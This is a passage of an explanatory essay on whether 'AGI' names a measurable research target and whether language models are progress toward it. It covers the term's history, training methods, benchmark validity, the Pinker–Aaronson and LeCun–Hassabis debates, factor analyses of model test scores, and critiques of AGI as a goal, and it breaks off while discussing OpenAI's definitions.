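# Is AGI a measurable research target, and are language models progress toward it?

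## What "AGI" and "scaled pattern matching" mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with the breadth and flexibility of human intelligence. Several large AI companies name it as their goal and hope to reach it with language models. These are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of text, then usually trained further with feedback on their answers and actions. Critics object that the term AGI doesn't refer to anything measurable. They also argue that language models match patterns in their training data on an ever larger scale, and that this is not clear progress toward general intelligence.

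### Where the term came from

The first known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Gubrud warned that self-replicating molecular factories, or arms production fully automated by advanced AI, would destabilise any confrontation between roughly equal powers, because each side would feel pressure to arm first. Gubrud defined this kind of AI as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that could do almost any industrial or military task that would otherwise require a person's intelligence. The criterion was whether they could replace people in jobs ranging from organising a mine to flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. They did not have to be conscious or work like a brain.

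A second group arrived at the same phrase a few years later. The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI, and Goertzel thought its provisional title, "Real AI", was too controversial. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel (2011) recalls that he emailed friends for something better "in 2002 or so", and that Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, dates the coinage to 2001 and says Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper.

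Goertzel and Pennachin had considered "strong AI" but disliked it, because it implied that every existing system was "weak" and because philosophers already used it for the thesis that a machine that behaves as if it had a mind really has one. They also liked that "AGI" recalled the general factor in psychology, the single statistical variable that accounts for much of the correlation between people's scores on different mental tests. The complaint that "AGI" is vague is about as old as the term's popularity, and Goertzel, who did the most to spread the term, conceded much of it. He wrote that no real system will ever be totally general and that nobody has a fully clear idea of what intelligence means.

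The book's definition requires a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, the ability to solve varied complex problems in varied contexts, and the ability to learn to solve problems that the system did not know about when it was built. This adds a test of how a machine handles novelty to Gubrud's test of what work it can take over. A machine with a huge stock of ready-made skills might pass Gubrud's test but fail the novelty test, and much of the later dispute over language models is about whether they are such machines.

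Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American in *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that the term "AGI" caught on among researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks. The famous example was Deep Blue, the chess machine that beat Garry Kasparov. These researchers wanted to return to the original aim of building broadly capable, humanlike machines. Joanna Bryson, who was also working in AI at the time, remembers the term as a pejorative that separated researchers doing meaningful work from those wasting their time, although many of the "narrow" projects later helped the whole field. The researchers who wanted broader machines felt despised too. Goertzel recalls in Musser (2026), *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that in the 1990s colleagues considered anyone who talked of building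 thinking machines "a nutcase".

Mitchell describes how common definitions of AGI gradually dropped physical tasks, such as turning doorknobs and doing laundry, which robots still struggled with. The definitions narrowed first to mastery of cognitive tasks, then to whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Companies later wrote their own definitions based on paid work. Other people have raised the standard, so "AGI" now often means a machine far better than any human. Musser concludes that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

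### How developers build a current system

In the first stage, pre-training, developers collect an enormous body of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model is a network with a very large number of adjustable connection strengths, called weights or parameters. It reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then changes the weights slightly so that the actual next token would have received a higher probability, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The network learns whatever helps it predict the next token, without anyone programming in rules of grammar or facts of geography.

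The usual score for this stage is perplexity. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its loss is −log *p*. Log-perplexity is the average loss over a text that developers kept out of training, and a lower figure means better prediction. In natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of about 37% for the correct token, and 0.80 to about 45%.

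Developers then post-train the model. They show it good examples to imitate and reward answers that human raters prefer. For mathematics and programming, they can use a program instead of raters. The model attempts a problem many times, the program checks each attempt, and the training procedure changes the weights to make successful kinds of attempt more likely. This is reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, which are tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. Unlike pre-training, it rewards attempts that succeed, whether or not a human ever wrote anything similar.

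Developers also train models to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each token a model produces becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can build on partial results and use more computation on hard questions by writing more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until someone grinds it and sits dry until someone drowns it. A model that answered immediately said "sugar cube" and gave made-up reasons why it fitted. A reasoning model listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, ruled out the two that fitted poorly, and answered "coffee bean". The method can also produce pages of repetitive or irrelevant steps.

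The last part is the harness, the software around the model. A language model by itself only produces text. The harness treats some of that text as commands to run a search, open a file or execute a program. It carries out each command, adds the result to the model's input and lets the model continue. With stored notes for memory and enough repetitions of this loop, the model becomes an agent that can work on a task for hours.

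### What scaling adds, and why critics speak of pattern matching

Scaling means improving a model by adding computing power, data and parameters rather than by changing its design. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year and training data about two and a half times a year. Separately, better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of two to six each year.

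Scaling improves a model's predictions, and new abilities have tended to appear as prediction improved. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by the company's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, describes this pattern in its own models. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, and GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its input. GPT-3.5, at a log-perplexity of about 0.99 (where lower is better), could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make productive use of written reasoning. Models below 0.8 brought major new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which ability would appear at which score. According to Mint's *Explained* (2026), he also notes that the score corresponds to no task people care about and captures none of the large gains from written reasoning.

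Scaling pre-training also accounts for only part of language models' progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's curve barely moves in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The company's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, and pre-training began to improve again only with GPT-5.3. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, goes further in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026), attributing much of the recent advance to code interpreters, automatic checking and harnesses, and denying that it vindicates scaling. OpenAI's later figures weaken that as a general explanation because they show prediction itself improving fast in 2026. However, they cover only OpenAI's models, and Marcus was writing about another company's.

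Critics use "pattern matching" to mean producing output from statistical regularities in training data without understanding what the output is about. If a training text contains "17 × 24 = 408", for example, a network can lower its loss on that line by learning to multiply, by memorizing the line, or by picking up a rough rule about how such products tend to end. The loss is the same in each case, but critics suspect that models rely mostly on memorized text and rough rules. They cite results such as one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which adding irrelevant information to mathematics problems significantly reduced models' accuracy.

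Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google draws the opposite conclusion from the same training task. He tells Musser that predicting the next word well enough requires considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar, so a model that masters language also acquires a much broader capacity. The phrase "pattern matching" therefore combines a fact about how models are trained with a conclusion about what they understand. Pre-training does fit statistical regularities, but we can't tell from that alone whether the resulting network has understood anything.

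### Measuring a quality that is hard to define

An operational definition specifies which measurement determines whether a term applies. A driving test provides one for "qualified driver". People may disagree about what makes a good driver, so the licensing authority has an examiner ride with the learner for a set time, count faults, and pass anyone who stays under the limit. "Someone who drives well in all conditions" may be closer to what people want, but it doesn't specify what the examiner should count.

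Construct validity concerns whether the test measures good driving. A learner who passes on quiet streets in daylight may be a danger on a motorway in the rain. AI test results can mislead in the same way. Lee (2026) observes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that most AI tests use tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to check. In a real workplace, it may be unclear what needs doing, the goal may shift, and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether someone did the job well. Mitchell adds that passing the bar exam means less for a machine than for a person, because a person who passes also has other abilities that nobody needs to test, whereas a machine's score may reflect stored text.

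A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. Benchmarks are vulnerable to contamination, where the test questions or close variants appear in a model's training data, so the model can score well because it has already seen them. *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (Science News, 2025) describes a suspected case. OpenAI's o3 model solved more than a quarter of the very hard problems in the FrontierMath benchmark, but OpenAI had paid for the benchmark's development and had access to the test data while it was developing o3. To guard against contamination, Burnell and colleagues recommend private test sets that an independent party audits.

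They raise two further difficulties. The same system can give very different results on repeated runs of one task, so a single success proves little. Testers must also decide whether to test the model alone or together with its harness, the software and tools around it. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, since that is what people use. They accept the awkward consequence that a model then counts as more intelligent when someone attaches better tools to it.

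The driving test has faults, but unlike AGI, it has an authority that can impose a pass mark and accident records to check that mark against.

### Two criticisms, and six positions on them

The first criticism concerns AGI as a research target. Its mild form is that there is no agreed test for AGI. Even the AGI Society, which exists to promote AGI, says so in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said "I do think we're there", but neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold. More work on tests might resolve this mild form of the criticism, but it would not answer the strong form, which is that no test could succeed because there is no such quality to find.

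The second criticism is that language models are not clearly getting closer to general intelligence as they become larger and better trained, even if we accept that the term has at least a rough meaning.

A person can hold either view without the other. Marcus rejects the claim that language models are on the way to general intelligence, yet he and Miles Brundage have proposed ten tasks and would take success on eight as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI, so he must think the target is testable. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Science News that language models were useful in many ways and that he did not think it mattered whether they were generally intelligent. In their strongest forms, the two criticisms conflict. If "AGI" doesn't refer to anything, then "no progress toward AGI" is as true of a pocket calculator as of a language model. A criticism of language models in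 particular requires some idea of what general intelligence would look like.

The main positions are these:

- The psychologist Alison Gopnik and others hold that general intelligence does not exist, in machines or in people, because different problems call for different abilities that can conflict with one another.
- Some researchers leave that question aside and argue that AGI is a poor goal for research, since a target this vague gives no guidance on what to build.
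- Others, Burnell and colleagues among them, think the vagueness curable and try to turn AGI into a measurement, usually by comparing machines with people across a range of abilities.
- A different group of critics argues that impressive output, however fluent or correct, does not show understanding.
- Marcus and others argue that better language models, useful as they are, are not progress toward AGI.
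- Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig maintain that general intelligence is already here, and that it came with the language models of 2023 or earlier.

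## The argument that general intelligence does not exist

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker argued in 2022 that there is no general intelligence for a test to measure. He was debating Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist about to spend a year working on AI safety at OpenAI. Aaronson published the first round on his blog as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), and a second followed a month later.

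### Pinker's case and Aaronson's replies

Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A basketball strategy that is clever for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose, and a strategy that works under professional rules may fail under college rules. He argues that goals have to come from outside reasoning and that no physical system knows every law of the world it operates in. He concludes that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He expects engineers to keep building better gadgets, and he thinks nobody should care whether the best automated driver would also make a good babysitter. He finds most definitions of AGI either circular, since "smarter than humans in every way" leaves "smarter" undefined, or mystical, since they describe a power to solve any problem.

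Psychologists do measure a general factor, *g*, which they call general intelligence. Pinker defends *g* as a way to compare people but thinks it is irrelevant to AI, just as horsepower is useful for comparing cars but doesn't explain how they move. In Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, the second round of their debate, Pinker also compares *g* to a consumer magazine's overall rating. Cars with powerful engines may tend to have good sound systems too, but an engineer learns nothing about engines from that. By the 1970s, a few lines of code could recall strings of digits far better than any person, and similar programs did well on other parts of IQ tests, but they brought no one closer to a cure for cancer.

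The weak step in Pinker's argument is inferring many intelligences from many strategies. Andrew Gauthier, a reader who commented on the first round, pointed out that a single basketball player can work out strategies for both sets of rules, and can also drive a car and empty a dishwasher. People who speak of general intelligence mean whatever lets one system produce all those strategies. Pinker could answer that this ability is a bundle of separate mechanisms, but that would be a theory of how general intelligence works and wouldn't show that the phrase is meaningless.

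Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of general intelligence or superintelligence, so he gave the example of a machine that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said in a given situation but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would find special relativity in hours and general relativity a few days later. If the mind is a computation, such a machine is possible in principle, because it could simulate Einstein's brain neuron by neuron, and whether anyone can build it is an engineering question. If it could talk with equally fast copies of John von Neumann and Jane Austen, most people would call the combined system superintelligent.

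Pinker replied that in many areas "Einstein was no Einstein", since Einstein was poor at quantum physics in later life and thought only a world government could save mankind. Pinker also argued that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so a thousandfold speed-up would help little with the search, and experiments would take just as long. Aaronson thought the point about search overlooked the simulated Einstein's abilities. It would already have the real Einstein's talent for finding short cuts through the space of theories, and would also be faster. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who often writes with Gary Marcus, wrote that if you sped up a mediocre physicist of 1910 by a factor of a thousand, you would expect thousands of mediocre papers. He doubted that anyone could say how much more a fast Einstein would have discovered after general relativity.

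These are good reasons to expect less from a fast Einstein than Aaronson did. The idea is still meaningful, because people can only argue about how much such a machine would discover if they understand what it is. The example makes a machine with human breadth conceivable, but it leaves open whether that breadth comes from one quality that engineers could keep increasing, since a simulated brain might contain a hundred unrelated mechanisms.

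By the second round Pinker had changed his position and accepted that one could define "superintelligence" and recognise it, as one could recognise Superman, but he held that it corresponds to no single phenomenon. Nobody expects steroids to lead to X-ray vision, he argued, although Superman has both great strength and X-ray vision. Aaronson replied with an imaginary nineteenth-century sceptic who asks why one "superpower" should let a device connect friends, play music, keep a calendar and do hard sums. The general-purpose computer later did all of these. Aaronson also asked why human brains should be near any physical limit, given that they had to fit through the birth canal and run on very little energy.

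In his last reply, Pinker argued that engineers never built the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners people once predicted because they would have been very hard to make and of doubtful benefit, and it was unclear to him who would pay to duplicate a whole human being. Aaronson thought much of this came down to timescale. The dispute had moved from whether the concept made sense to what engineers would manage to build and when, and neither man conceded.

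### Are people general?

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast in late 2025 that the concept of general intelligence makes no sense, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised. He gave the example of chess, which people are bad at because they can't hold enough positions in memory to search the tree of possible moves.

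*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) develops the example of chess. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human player in history, yet programs that play far better are not especially hard to write. The paper argues that Carlsen looks good at chess only because other people are so bad at it. It also argues that evolution made people good at what survival required, such as moving around and understanding what they see, and that people mistake this range for generality because they can't perceive what lies outside it.

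Alison Gopnik uses young children as an example of abilities in conflict. She told Scientific American that they learn fast and flexibly because their minds are changing so quickly, but plan poorly for the long term for the same reason. She expects similar trade-offs in machines and calls AGI "a very good marketing slogan". Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, doubts that IQ tests measure anything fundamental. Schoolchildren now pass calculus classes that almost everyone would have failed a few centuries ago, and he explains this by accumulated knowledge and changed priorities, without supposing that children have become more intelligent.

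Gopnik's trade-off is real within one brain at one time, but the same child grows into an adult who can plan, and a larger system might have room for both abilities. LeCun's chess example shows that people fall far short of the best possible play, which supports the argument only if "general" means "best at everything". We don't usually use the word that way, since we call doctors general practitioners even though they are not the best doctors for every disease.

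### Counting what a brain could compute

LeCun also makes an argument that he calls "quasi-mathematical" in AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun: Benchmarks for Human-Level Intelligence*. He treats each of the optic nerve's fibres, of which there are about a million, as a bit that is on or off, and considers every yes-or-no question that someone could ask about the resulting pattern.

There are 2^*n* possible patterns of *n* bits. A yes-or-no function assigns one of two answers to each pattern, so the number of functions is 2^(2^*n*). One bit gives two patterns and four functions: always yes, always no, copy the bit, or reverse it. Three bits give eight patterns and 2^8 = 256 functions. Ten bits give 2^1024 functions, a number with more than 300 digits. For a million bits, the exponent alone has 301,030 digits.

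Suppose a brain can store 10^15 bits. It has at most 2^(10^15) settings, each of which computes one function, so it can compute at most that many functions. Specifying an arbitrary function of *n* bits takes 2^*n* bits, one for each input pattern. Since 2^50 is slightly more than 10^15, this brain could not compute every function of 50 inputs, let alone a million. The fraction of visual functions it could compute is effectively zero.

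The arithmetic is correct, but it applies equally to every computer anyone could build, so it gives no reason to think brains are more specialised than other machines. Nearly all of the functions it counts are tables of random answers that no rule shorter than the table itself can describe, and nobody could state such a problem or would want it solved.

LeCun gives a stronger example in the same interview, in which a surgeon rearranges the fibres of the optic nerve in a fixed but scrambled order. All the information still reaches the brain, but points next to each other in the world arrive far apart in the visual cortex, where neurons mostly connect to their neighbours. LeCun says a person could never learn to see again. The problem has as much structure as ordinary vision, and an artificial network that connects every input to every unit in its first layer would learn the scrambled images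 as easily as normal ones. So there are problems with simple rules that people cannot learn to solve, and their brains rely on assumptions about the world that happen to be true.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied to LeCun on X in December 2025, and Elon Musk sided with Hassabis. Hassabis called LeCun "just plain incorrect" and accused him of "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Universal intelligence would mean acting well in every computable environment, a standard that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter once expressed as a formula. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he claimed that a general architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described brains and AI foundation models as "approximate Turing Machines", meaning that they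 come close to an idealised computer that can run any program. On the chess example, he granted that Carlsen has limited time and memory, but he was impressed that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, and had gone on to develop science and the Boeing 747.

Goldfeder and colleagues answer that, even if brains are approximately Turing machines, real people have finite memory, time and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They are right that the Turing-machine argument gives Hassabis little support. A laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, but someone has to write the program, and being able to run it is different from being able to discover it from experience. The 747 is better evidence. Nothing in human evolution selected for aircraft design, so whatever people use to design aircraft must work well beyond the tasks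 that shaped it. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves write that people can quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things". They object to calling this "general" and would rather talk about how fast a system adapts, so the remaining disagreement is more about the word than about what people can do.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to a theorem. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved that no method of search or optimisation beats every other across all possible problems. The corresponding result for learning is that any two methods do equally well on cases outside their training data when we average over all possible problems with equal weight.

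Suppose three switches control a lamp in some unknown way. The switches have eight settings, so there are 256 possible wirings. A learner has tried every setting except the one with all three switches up, and the lamp was on exactly when the first switch was up. Learner A expects this pattern to continue and predicts that the lamp will be on for the eighth setting. Learner B expects the pattern to break and predicts that it will be off. Two wirings fit the seven observations. A is right if the lamp always follows the first switch, and B is right if it does so except when all three switches are up. Any other seven observations would also have left two wirings, with opposite answers for the eighth setting. Over all 256 wirings, A and B are therefore each right 50% of the time, the same as a coin toss.

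The result depends on treating every wiring as equally likely. Electricians don't wire houses at random, so in a real house A would nearly always beat B. The wider world has similar regularities. Neighbouring points in a scene tend to look alike, and causes tend to have the same effects from one day to the next. A learner that relies on such regularities will do well on a very wide range of real problems and badly on structureless ones, which make up most of the possible problems. Although the theorem rules out a learner that is best on every possible problem, it allows one that is broadly good in a world like ours, which is all that most people mean by general intelligence.

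Goldfeder and colleagues give a second version of the argument that doesn't depend on imaginary problems. Energy is finite, so a system that uses it on a few tasks should outperform one that spreads it over many, and a system that spread it over infinitely many would have none left for each. This argument would be decisive if tasks had nothing in common, but if learning to program also makes a system better at mathematics, the same effort improves both. We can try to measure how much different tasks have in common.

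### What test scores have in common

The method comes from psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people's scores on very different mental tests all correlated positively, and he proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain this. A common way to look for such a factor is principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between test-takers, called the first component. If ten tests were uncorrelated, the first component would capture little more than a tenth of the variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that in people it typically captures 40–60%. Factor analysis, a related method, tries to exclude whatever is peculiar to a single test and explain only the variance that tests share, so its percentages are not strictly comparable with those from principal component analysis.

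Several studies have treated language models as the test-takers. Ryan Burnell, who later led the work on *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, did this first in 2023 with three colleagues and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac followed in 2024 with a much larger sample and found one dominant factor. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), the research group Epoch AI analysed the scores behind its own capability index. Four analyses from 2026 use other collections of scores: Krakauer's, Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Zhu's *One Capability or Many?*, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*.

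| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variance on the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and three colleagues, 2023 | 29 | 27 | 33% of shared variance |
| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | those with at least 8 scores | up to 39 | about 50% |
| Kearns, 2026 | drawn from a leaderboard of 4,576 | 19 | 72% of shared variance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, 2026 | 156 | 10 | 75% |
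| Krakauer, 2026 | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu, 2026 | 96 | 12 | 79% |

The figures vary partly because the studies use different models and tests. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement over the number of factors to changing populations of models and to sets of benchmarks too narrow to represent the full range of cognitive tasks. But even Burnell's three factors correlated with one another. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations*, the median correlation is 0.68 between tests of different kinds and 0.79 between tests of the same kind. Zhu's data, from July 2026, include four tests meant to represent professional work or multi-step tool use. These tests did not form a separate factor. A plain average of a model's other scores predicted 77% of the variation in them, and using three factors instead raised that only to 81%.

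We would not expect a large shared factor if language models were collections of unrelated skills. But such a factor can arise without any general ability, and it might have done so here in several ways.

Testing a mix of old and new models can make abilities look more closely related than they are. If we tested children aged four to fourteen on reading, running and reaching a high shelf, one component would account for most of the variation, because older children do better at all three. Old and new language models differ in the same way, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task. Researchers can correct for this by estimating how each score rises with release date and analysing only the variation that is left. When Krakauer did this, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu used the share of common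 variance, which fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but with only 96 models, the uncertainty range for the change ran from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. In both analyses, a substantial common component remained after the adjustment.

Model size is another possible explanation for the dominant factor. Kearns argues that the factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for the number of parameters, which accounted for 47% of the variation in the one he found. He reports that it disappears in a better statistical model, which accounts for size and for the S-shaped curve along which scores usually rise. In that model, two factors explain most of the common variance, with 41% and 36%. But when he allowed for the curve and left size out, the dominant factor split almost the same way, into 41% and 37%, so the change of curve caused the split. Zhu tried a similar transformation on newer language models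 and found that it made the first factor larger. Kearns's simpler check is more informative. When he removed the effect of size from every score, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains some of the overlap, but most of it remains.

Extra parameters may be what gives a model more general ability, and newer models are better partly because their developers have made real progress, as Zhu points out. So size and date aren't really competing explanations, and subtracting their effects also removes some of the general ability we are looking for.

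Shared training is harder to deal with because no adjustment removes it. Developers train models on overlapping text from the internet and work to improve scores on the same published tests. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds, which would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers pay to improve each one because customers want models that can do everything.

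Epoch AI sees slight evidence for the contingent world in its second, much smaller component. This component separates models that are good at acting as agents but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics from models with the opposite profile. Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models cluster at the agentic end. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents. The large sums that developers spend on training data for particular industries also suggest the contingent world. But early language models trained on largely unsorted web text beat specialised systems at one language task after another, which suggests the deep world.

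Krakauer thinks the general factor is already weakening. On four tests, its share of the variance in scores fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024, when developers began to train models for long written reasoning. That would support Gopnik and LeCun's view, but the later group contains only four models. Even random scores for four models on four tests would produce a large first component, so we can infer very little from the 64% figure. When Krakauer instead added models one at a time without removing older ones, the share stayed above 90%.

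He also looks for trade-offs underneath the general factor. After he removed it from the scores of 19 models on five tests, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. Most of this is a result of arithmetic rather than the conflict between abilities that Gopnik describes. When five tests contribute almost equally to a factor, what remains after subtracting it must roughly cancel out across the five, which alone forces the average correlation to about −0.25. The more interesting result is that hard mathematics grouped with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with short programming problems. With only 19 models, this is at most a hint of specialisation.

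None of this refutes Pinker's objection. A single statistical factor does not require a single mechanism, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued against Spearman in 1916. Suppose a mind consists of thousands of small, independent skills, and each test draws on a random half of them. Any two tests then share about half their skills and correlate at 0.5. With twelve such tests, the first component captures 54% of the variance, about what psychologists find in people, although the imagined mind has no general ability. The factor also describes only how models differ from one another. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that some tests are trivial for people and hard for models, so a single scale of difficulty does not work for both.

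But the absence of a single mechanism isn't enough to support Pinker's conclusion. If thousands of small skills combine so that a system can handle most of what it encounters, the system is general in the sense that Gubrud and Goertzel had in mind, however it works internally. For deciding what to build next, it matters more whether work on one ability improves others. Epoch AI suggests giving models an unusual test that has not leaked into their training data and checking whether the scores follow the general factor. Outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, though, so they can't tell which tests would be unusual.

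## The argument that AGI is a poor goal for research

Even if general intelligence exists, it could be a bad goal for research. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for this view. Its sixteen co-authors, from universities, companies and research institutes, presented it at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. They deliberately don't define AGI, because the disagreement over its meaning is part of their subject. They describe six "traps", or obstacles to choosing good research goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

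### How a vague goal can lead to bad science

They call one trap the Illusion of Consensus. People who use the same word assume they share a goal, so they never discuss where they differ. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* has an example from 2026. Jensen Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already been achieved, but by AGI he meant only an AI agent that could create a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

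The trap called Supercharging Bad Science begins with underspecification, which means researchers don't say exactly what they are trying to achieve. One result is claims that nobody can refute. A single wrong answer would refute the claim that a model can multiply any two three-digit numbers. But calling a model "a step toward AGI" rules out very little, because its developers can decide afterwards which abilities count. If the model improved at mathematics but not at planning, they can say that mathematics was the important part.

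Earlier in 2026, Greg Brockman said he was "basically 70 to 80% there" on AGI. He expected a system with uneven abilities that could still do almost any intellectual task people do at a computer. But he gave no way of counting those tasks, so nobody could have checked his estimate.

Underspecification also produces invalid tests, because a vague goal hardly limits what researchers may choose to measure. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mention a model that could link objects in a picture to their wider context, which its developers presented as evidence of "imagination". The test may have measured the linking well, but that doesn't give it construct validity as a test of imagination.

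A vague goal also makes it harder to distinguish exploratory research, which looks for hypotheses, from confirmatory research, which tests a hypothesis chosen in advance. Suppose a team tries a new model on twenty tasks and it improves on three. This is a useful exploratory finding, but some improvements will appear by chance, so the team should test those three again on fresh data. If the team's stated aim was "progress toward AGI", improvement on any three tasks would have looked like the predicted result, and the team may never notice that it made no prediction. Eryk Salvaggio, one of the co-authors, says in Hendrix (2025), *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, that AI developers tend to ask whether a system works, while a scientist would also ask whether it works for the reason they expected.

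Borhane Blili-Hamelin concedes in the same interview that every problem in this part of the paper exists independently of AGI. The argument therefore depends on the pursuit of AGI making these problems worse. The mechanism is plausible, but researchers would still compete for the top place on benchmarks if everyone stopped using the term. The paper also doesn't compare research that invokes AGI with research that doesn't, so we can't tell how much of the bad science would disappear without the term.

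### Who chooses the goal

Another trap, Presuming Value-Neutrality, is to treat a goal as purely technical when it depends on social or ethical choices. Three of the co-authors had developed this point in *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024), which argues that intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. For example, a doctor who calls a patient healthy is describing the patient's body and also judging that its condition is good. Similarly, anyone who defines AGI has to decide which abilities are worth having.

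Existing definitions make these choices differently. Some count only paid work, which treats other work as less valuable. Mustafa Suleyman, now Microsoft's AI chief, proposed testing whether a machine can turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed testing whether a machine can make coffee in an ordinary American home, which requires a body. In *Levels of AGI*, Morris and colleagues (2023) leave out physical tasks. They also judge systems only by what they can do, so a machine would not need to be conscious or to learn as children do.

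This is a good argument against anyone who presents one definition as the neutral, scientific one. It doesn't show that AGI is unmeasurable. Doctors measure blood pressure although health is a thick concept, and AI researchers could say openly which abilities they value and then test for them. *Unsocial Intelligence* doesn't treat the values as a flaw, and mainly calls for people to state them and argue about them.

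The remaining three traps also concern how researchers choose goals:

- **Goal Lottery:** A goal wins because of luck or incentives, without enough scientific or social merit. Researchers neglected deep learning, the method behind today's models, for decades while industry put its money into hand-written expert systems.
- **Generality Debt:** Developers call a system "general" and put off deciding what it is for. The paper lists eight meanings of the word in machine learning, including handling many tasks, accepting many kinds of data and doing well on unfamiliar data. Engineers normally test a product under its standard operating conditions, but nobody can list those for a system meant to do anything.
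- **Normalized Exclusion:** The people a technology will affect, experts in other fields and researchers without huge computing budgets have little say. Margaret Mitchell, another co-author, used to work on assistive technology, where the goal is to help a particular person, and she told Hendrix that AGI pushes such work aside.

In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), Alex Hanna and Emily Bender make a more hostile version of the argument about incentives. They call AGI "a vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance, and say it helps technology executives collect billions in private and public money while avoiding accountability. They quote SoftBank's Masayoshi Son, who said AGI was coming "very, very soon" when he helped announce the Stargate data-centre project at the White House in January 2025.

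The incentive to keep "AGI" vague is real, but people can profit from using a term loosely even when it also has a precise use. If the term stays vague because vagueness is profitable, we should look at what companies do when vagueness might cost them money. OpenAI and Microsoft were in that position for several years.

### OpenAI's definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition doesn't specify what to measure, because "most economically valuable work" could mean most jobs, most hours or most wages, and "humans" could mean average workers or the best ones.

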